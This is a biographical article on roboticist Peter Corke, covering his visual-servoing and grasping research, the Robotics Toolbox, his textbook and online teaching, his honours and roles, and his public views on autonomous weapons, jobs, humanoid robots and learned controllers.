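At each pixel, Q is the estimated quality of a grip centred there, from 0 to 1, Φ is the angle to which the gripper should turn, and W is how wide it should open. The software smooths Q, finds its highest point and takes the angle and width from the same pixel. The researchers trained the network on 885 images in which people had marked good grips, cropping and rotating them to make 8,840. The network has only 62,420 adjustable parameters, compared with up to 60 million in rival networks, and the whole calculation takes 19 milliseconds.

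That was fast enough for visual servoing. A camera on the wrist took 30 depth images a second, and after each one the controller set the velocity of the hand to

v = λ(T_g − T_f)

where T_g is the position and orientation of the chosen grip, T_f is that of the fingers, and λ is the gain. This is position-based control, as in the 1996 tutorial, so the law needs no interaction matrix. If two grips were about equally good, the hand could have dithered between them, so the software took the three best and chose the one nearest to its previous choice.

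The researchers tested the system on household objects and on 3D-printed shapes designed to be awkward. During each attempt, someone moved the object at least 10 cm and turned it at least 25 degrees. The robot still picked up the household objects in 106 of 120 attempts (88 per cent) and the awkward shapes in 66 of 80 (83 per cent), about as often as when nothing moved. In a moving pile it succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, against 77 per cent for an earlier system, but each system made fewer than 100 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Each object moved only once per attempt, which is easier to handle than continuous movement.

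In another test, the researchers deliberately made the arm inaccurate, so that a command to move in one direction also moved it in the others. At the worst setting, the robot succeeded in as few as 38 per cent of attempts without camera feedback. With feedback, it succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts with the awkward shapes and 73 per cent with the household objects. Feedback could not correct all of the error because the camera stopped giving good depth readings when the fingers were about 7 cm from the object, so the robot made the last part of the move without it.

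GG-CNN proposes only two-fingered grips from directly above, and other software has to select the object and plan the arm's movement. Research has since moved on to harder tasks. Doctoral theses that Corke supervised at QUT dealt with deformable objects (2023) and with handling objects from a moving base (2024). By 2025 much of the field had turned to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that produce a robot's movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. Examples from that year include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

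### The toolbox and the textbook

Corke's teaching reached people long before he had students at QUT. In the 1990s he began giving away the Robotics Toolbox, a collection of functions for MATLAB, a commercial mathematics program. The toolbox does calculations that robotics students would otherwise have to program from scratch.

A simple one is to find where an arm's hand is from the angles of its joints. Take a flat arm with two links, each 1 m long. If the first joint is at 30 degrees and the second bends a further 60 degrees, the hand is at

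x = cos 30° + cos 90° = 0.87 m, y = sin 30° + sin 90° = 1.5 m

The reverse problem is harder, because it can have more than one answer. Joint angles of 90 and −60 degrees put the hand in exactly the same place, with the elbow on the other side. Most industrial arms have six joints and move in three dimensions, and working the problem out by hand takes pages of algebra. With the Python version of the toolbox, a student can do it for the Puma 560, the arm that Corke used in Pennsylvania, in a few lines:

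```python
import roboticstoolbox as rtb
puma = rtb.models.DH.Puma560()
T = puma.fkine(puma.qn)                  # joint angles to hand position
answer = puma.ikine_LM(T)                # hand position to joint angles
path = rtb.jtraj(puma.qz, answer.q, 50)  # a smooth move in 50 steps
puma.plot(path.q)                        # animate the arm
```

The toolbox also covers forces and motors, route planning and map building for wheeled robots, and quadrotors. The MATLAB version is free, but users must pay for MATLAB itself. Corke and Jesse Haviland removed that cost with a version in Python, which is free. They described it in 2021 in *Not your grandmother's toolbox*.

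Corke's textbook, *Robotics, Vision and Control*, uses the software throughout, so readers can run and change the examples. It came out in 2011, followed by a second edition in 2017 and a third, with separate Python and MATLAB versions, in 2023.

He taught introductory and advanced robotics at QUT in much the same way. He told Times Higher Education that many students find the mathematics intimidating, but that robotics is "mathematics implemented". If students see an algorithm solve a real problem first, they have a reason to learn how it works. He used just enough formal theory and added some history and "whimsy".

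### Courses for anyone

In 2015 Corke and QUT opened free online courses in robotics and robotic vision. The Centre's report for that year says more than 30,000 students from 100 countries had taken them. He then broke the material into more than 200 short lessons that people could watch in any order, and launched them in May 2017 as the Robot Academy, according to Robohub's *The Robot Academy* (2017). Teachers could make their own lists of lessons for a class. By the end of 2020 people had viewed the lessons more than 1.5 million times.

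Corke made this material "in the cracks" between his other duties, with help from a team at QUT. In the same interview he said that recorded lectures help students with busy lives, but he thought they made for a poorer education overall.

QUT's profile says the software, book and online lessons have together taught robotics to millions of students. That may be true, but the dated figures don't establish it, because one person can watch dozens of lessons and many people who start a free online course never finish it. *Professor Peter Corke*, a profile by the Australian Academy of Technology and Engineering (ATSE), calls his toolbox the most downloaded in robotics but gives no number. The Centre's profile of him, from 2020 or later, lists more than 30,000 citations and an h-index of 77, meaning that 77 of his publications had each received at least 77 citations.

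### Honours

In 2017 the Australian government named Corke University Teacher of the Year. The Department of Education and Training's *Australian Awards for University Teaching* (2017) said that he had transformed robotics education at QUT and more widely, and cited his project-based courses, software, textbook and online lessons. Corke had thought of himself as a researcher who did a bit of teaching, but said the award made him feel that he might be a teacher who did research. According to AAUTN, it also led him to start planning a career that involved more teaching.

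QUT made him a Distinguished Professor the same year, and the Academy of Technology and Engineering elected him a fellow for his work on visual servoing, sensor networks and quadrotors, his online teaching and the toolbox. The academy also credited him with creating a subfield of robotics in which robots can act without precise calibration. That overstates his role, since his own 1989 paper cites earlier work on steering robots by camera.

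The Australian Academy of Science elected him in 2019. It credited him with giving visual servoing a solid foundation in theory and practice and applying it to robots in the air, in the sea and on land. It also praised him for making the field accessible through his books, courses and software. In 2020 the IEEE society gave him its George Saridis Leadership Award, again for robot vision and education.

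## Present roles and public views on robots and AI, to December 2026

Corke left his full-time post at QUT in January 2024, after 14 years there. He now holds the honorary title of Distinguished Emeritus Professor at QUT and is an adjunct professor in its School of Electrical Engineering and Robotics. In November 2026, QUT still listed him on the supervision teams of two doctoral students, one working on legged robots for soft, uneven ground and the other on robot hands for picking crops in vertical farms.

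### Company and society posts

Sources disagree about Corke's role at LYRO Robotics, a company whose robots pick and pack goods. QUT calls him a technical advisor, while Control Design and LYRO's *Get to know us* call him chief roboticist. LYRO's page is the company's own account, but it may be out of date. It also describes him as chair of the Robotics Australia Group, an industry body. QUT listed him as chair of that group's Robotic Council in 2024, but his 2026 profile no longer does.

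He is also a technical advisor to Emesent, which makes drone-mapping systems, and to ARM Hub, a Brisbane organisation that helps manufacturers adopt robots. QUT listed both posts in November 2026, but is the only source for the one at ARM Hub. According to The Org, a directory of company staff, he also founded The Useful Robot Company in January 2024, the month he left full-time work, though a directory entry is weak evidence by itself.

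Corke's main role for the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society is as program co-chair of IROS 2028, a major international robotics conference to be held in Sydney from 2 to 6 October 2028. BESydney's *Australia's Robotics Research Credentials Open Door to $20b Global AI Robotics Industry* names him among the researchers behind the city's bid and forecasts 7,000 to 10,000 delegates. In July 2026, his IEEE member page also listed him on the advisory boards of two IEEE journals, one on field robotics and the other on robotics and automation in practice. The society's 2025 brochure instead listed him on the editorial board of the field robotics journal.

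### Two awards in 2025

In May 2025 Corke received the Joseph F. Engelberger Robotics Award for education at a ceremony in Detroit. The Association for Advancing Automation, a North American trade body, runs the award, which is named after a founder of the industrial robot business. A panel of industry leaders chooses the winners from industry nominations, and past chairs of the association's predecessor vote on them. Each winner receives $5,000 and a medallion. Machine Design's *How the 2025 Joseph F. Engelberger Robotics Awards Honorees Made Their Mark* (2025) attributes Corke's award to his free software, his textbook and the Robot Academy.

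Corke told Control Design that the award meant more to him because it came from industry. He had not set out to be an educator. The toolbox had taken "an untold number of Sundays", and he wrote the first edition of the book in a year off between jobs. He thought a university was perhaps right to put its own students ahead of people elsewhere who paid nothing, but his first online courses taught more students than QUT's first-year intake. He complained that robotics still lacked the agreed set of courses that computer science had, although the two industries began only about a decade apart.

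The same year, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society gave him its Distinguished Service Award for serving the robotics community through education and spreading knowledge. By then he had served three terms on the committee that runs the society and started its robotics history project.

### The letter on autonomous weapons

On 2 November 2017, while directing the Centre for Robotic Vision, Corke was one of 122 Australian researchers who signed an open letter to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), organised the letter, and hundreds of Canadian researchers sent their own government a similar one at the same time, according to UNSW.

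*An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017) opposed weapons that choose their targets and use lethal force without meaningful human control. Its signatories objected first on moral grounds, writing that such weapons "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line". They also argued that autonomous weapons would allow wars on a larger scale than ever before, and at speeds people could not follow. Nobody could supervise the individual decisions in a war that fast, so machines would in effect decide who lived and died.

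They asked Australia to become the 20th country to support a ban, and to do so at a United Nations conference on conventional weapons later that month. They also asked it to work for a new international agreement. UN talks on such weapons had begun in 2014 but had produced no ban by the time of the letter.

The letter's request was narrower than the ban on every military use of AI that its title suggests. The letter also left "meaningful human control" undefined. The definition matters because a soldier who has one second to approve each target that a computer proposes is formally in control, but has no time to judge whether the target is legitimate. The letter did not oppose military robots as such, so the military vehicle programme at QUT's Centre for Robotics, which Corke later directed, does not in itself contradict it.

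### Will robots take people's jobs?

In January 2018 Corke told Times Higher Education that the biggest misconception about his field was that "robots are going to take your job". He said roboticists at the time were happy if their robots did something useful for a few hours, but that robotics might eventually replace all physical labour. He asked what people would do then, how they would get what they needed to survive, whether society should ban the technology, and whether a universal basic wage was the answer. He did not answer these questions or endorse either measure.

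The two statements are consistent if one is about the near term and the other about the long term, and his wording ("right now", "perhaps in time") supports that reading. The state of the technology also supports it. Cartman had won an international competition six months earlier, but it was still much slower than a person and needed occasional help.

But the reassurance depended on how unreliable robots were in 2018, and Corke did not say how long that would last. A 25-year-old warehouse worker who read the interview could expect to work for another 40 years, which may well be long enough for the second statement to matter.

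He already thought robots could do some jobs. In GovInsider's *How robots and AI are transforming Australian farming* (2017), he said that fruit-picking robots were slower than people but could work 24 hours a day, and that the cost comparison was becoming interesting. He presented them as an answer to a labour shortage, because Australian farms had trouble finding pickers and relied on tourists on working holidays. A robot that fills a vacancy takes nobody's job, but this argument does not apply to work that attracts plenty of applicants. It also applies less clearly to hospitals, where he thought robots could help patients wash and get out of bed, and could cook and deliver meals. One reason he gave for automating manual work was its enormous cost, much of which is wages.

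State Library of Queensland's *The future of work is on our collective mind* (2017) summarises an ABC Radio interview in which Corke welcomed robots for dangerous and unpleasant work in mines and on farms. When a listener asked whether the social contract was breaking, he said he shared the growing concern that robots could take away people's sense of purpose and meaning, a problem that a basic wage would not solve.

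### Humanoid robots

By 2025 investors were putting large sums into humanoid robots, and Control Design asked Corke which recent developments interested him most. He chose humanoids, but was sceptical about much of their use in factories. Industrial arms already do many jobs with more speed, strength and accuracy than a person, and a humanoid would be worse at all three. Many of these jobs probably don't need two arms. Unlike an arm bolted to a pedestal, a humanoid also uses power just to stay upright.

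He saw a better case for humanoids in work that people still do because the tasks vary and require moving around the site. Even there, humanoids would have to compete with wheeled robots and conveyor belts, which are mature products, whereas humanoids were "still a promise". He thought industry might benefit more from humanoids' parts. Their developers had produced cheap, powerful joint motors, which could make ordinary robot arms cheaper.

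The argument is different at home, where the alternative to a humanoid is to automate every machine and chore separately. A robot with a human shape could use the saucepans, spoons and dishcloths that are already there. Japanese researchers had the same idea in the 1980s, but the technology was not ready.

Corke's main worry about humanoids in the home was falls, especially as people often propose them as carers for the elderly. A robot that lost its balance while helping a frail person could land on that person. This danger is hard to design out because cutting the power, which usually makes an industrial arm safe, makes a standing humanoid collapse. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m releases about 470 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from nearly 10 m.

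Corke compared the boom with the early days of self-driving cars. Investors had rushed in and the promised dates had passed. A few companies were getting close, but it had taken much longer than people expected, and they still relied heavily on remote human backup.

Evidence from 2026 supports much of this, although the robots have improved quickly. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026) in November, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin described the latest RoboCup, an international robot football competition. It drew 55 humanoid teams and included a demonstration match with 11 robots on each side. Humanoids were falling less often, and teams could run them without a person following behind. All RoboCup football will be humanoid from 2028.

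Yet Biswas said that humanoids were rarely the right choice for a practical job. To move a block, a robot on wheels only has to plan positions, because its base is stable. A humanoid also has to plan forces, velocities and accelerations, or it may fall over. Biswas thought a humanoid that could simply take a person's place did not yet exist, which is close to Corke's view of factories. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol also questioned the case for a general-purpose humanoid, suggesting that several robots of different shapes, working together, might match a person's range of abilities.

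Gill Pratt, who designed the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US competition for disaster robots, in 2012, is more optimistic. In an April 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, reposted as *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* (2026), he said that the time was right for humanoids because their brains had caught up. Better control would help most with varied work, where Corke already thought humanoids might compete, but they would still have to balance on two legs at workstations where a fixed arm can do the job.

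Falling less often may not make humanoid robots safe enough for homes. A humanoid that fell once in 1,000 hours would still fall about every four months if it worked eight hours a day, and Biswas gave no figure for how often current robots fall. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including falls and hardware failures, but that work on safety standards lagged behind the technology.

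### Films and edited videos

Corke thinks the public overestimates robots, and partly blames films. He told Control Design that characters such as C-3PO seem intelligent and capable because a person is inside the suit. Online videos add to the problem, since some show remote-controlled robots and others are sped up.

Either trick can hide what a buyer needs to know. If a person is controlling the robot, the video may show that its hands are good enough for the job, but it is little evidence that the robot can decide what to do. If a video runs at four times normal speed, a robot that appears to fold a shirt in 30 seconds takes two minutes. Corke said industrial customers care less about how a robot looks than about its cost, payload, speed and support, and how easily it fits into their plant.

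### Learned controllers

Corke called AI the obvious "megatrend" in robotics. One of the changes he described affects the subject he began with, feedback control. Much of industry uses PID controllers, which calculate a command u from the error e:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

The three terms respond to the present error, the error built up over time, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three gains, K₁ to K₃, and with a good model of the machine can work out whether it will settle or start to swing, as in the delayed camera example.

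A learned controller replaces the formula with a neural network. Training, often by trial and error in a simulator, sets the network's many internal numbers. Biswas said most modern humanoids use learned controllers to walk. The method can handle machines and surroundings that are too complicated for a simple formula, but nobody can work out the network's behaviour from its numbers the way an engineer can work out the formula's from its three gains. Corke had already co-written a paper in 2015 on learning to control a robot's motion from camera images.

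Corke spoke enthusiastically about AI in the Control Design interview, saying it solved "in one hit" the problems of understanding what a user wants and what is in the world. He said researchers were making good progress in connecting both kinds of understanding to movement within a single network.

In a more cautious paper that Corke co-wrote the same year, *A roadmap for AI in robotics*, Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argued that robots should combine learning with existing knowledge of physics and with control methods that offer provable guarantees. Robots lack the huge stores of training data that the internet provides for text and images, and collecting data by experiment can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Simulators help, but they still model contact and soft materials poorly. A network that relies on learning alone can also fail in ways that nobody can predict or fully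 explain. One remedy is to add a penalty during training whenever the network breaks a rule that keeps the machine stable. This makes violations less likely but does not guarantee that they never happen.

Corke was one of 11 authors and Aude Billard led the writing, so the paper is better evidence of what he was willing to endorse than of his own priorities.

### What to teach if AI can do the work

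Control Design also asked why young people should study science and engineering. Corke said he would once have pointed to the jobs, but he now valued robotics mainly because making a machine do something useful gives students a reason to learn. He did not know what the world would look like when children who were ten in 2025 started work in the late 2030s. He said some people expected artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) later in the decade. Even if it did not arrive, he found current AI and its rate of improvement "truly impressive".

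He therefore thought teachers would have to reconsider what they taught. Arithmetic and spelling had already become less important, and he asked whether engineering design would too. He thought people might still need to define the problem and check the result. He also wondered whether universities should assess students alone or together with the AI they use.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. If an AI proposes joint angles for the two-link arm, a student can confirm with a line of trigonometry that those angles put the hand in the right place. But the student still has to know that a second pair of angles also works, and that the elbow might hit a wall with one of the two. If Corke's suggestion is right, students may need less practice at calculating but just as much understanding of what they are checking.

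In 2018, Corke asked about physical labour, which he contrasted with the non-physical work that people in rich countries could do instead. By 2025, he was also asking about some of that non-physical work.

### Later interviews, regulation and catastrophic risk

On 25 November 2025 Corke appeared on ABC Radio National's *Breakfast* with Sally Sara, in a segment called "Changing Australia: Peter Corke and advancing robotics in Australia". The Australian Cobotics Centre (2025), where he had been an associate director, announced the segment but did not summarise his remarks. He also discussed humanoid robots and the economic and ethical effects of automation on the podcast Untangling Web3, in an undated episode online by May 2026. The episode notes define a robot by its ability to perceive, plan and act, but do not give his conclusions about those effects.

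Corke has no known public position on how governments should regulate AI in general, or on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Apart from the weapons letter, he came closest to discussing regulation in the roadmap. Billard and colleagues wrote that no regulator would approve robots for safety-critical work unless their behaviour was predictable and they met performance guarantees. They also asked how anyone could certify a robot that keeps learning after it goes on sale, since new training might make it forget something important. The paper does not propose a law or an agency to enforce such requirements.

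Corke has discussed the fear that robots will destroy humanity only as a theme in fiction. In the Control Design interview, he traced it from the *Terminator* films back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, *Frankenstein* and perhaps the legend of the Golem, to explain where the public gets its ideas about robots. He did not say how likely he thought such an outcome was.
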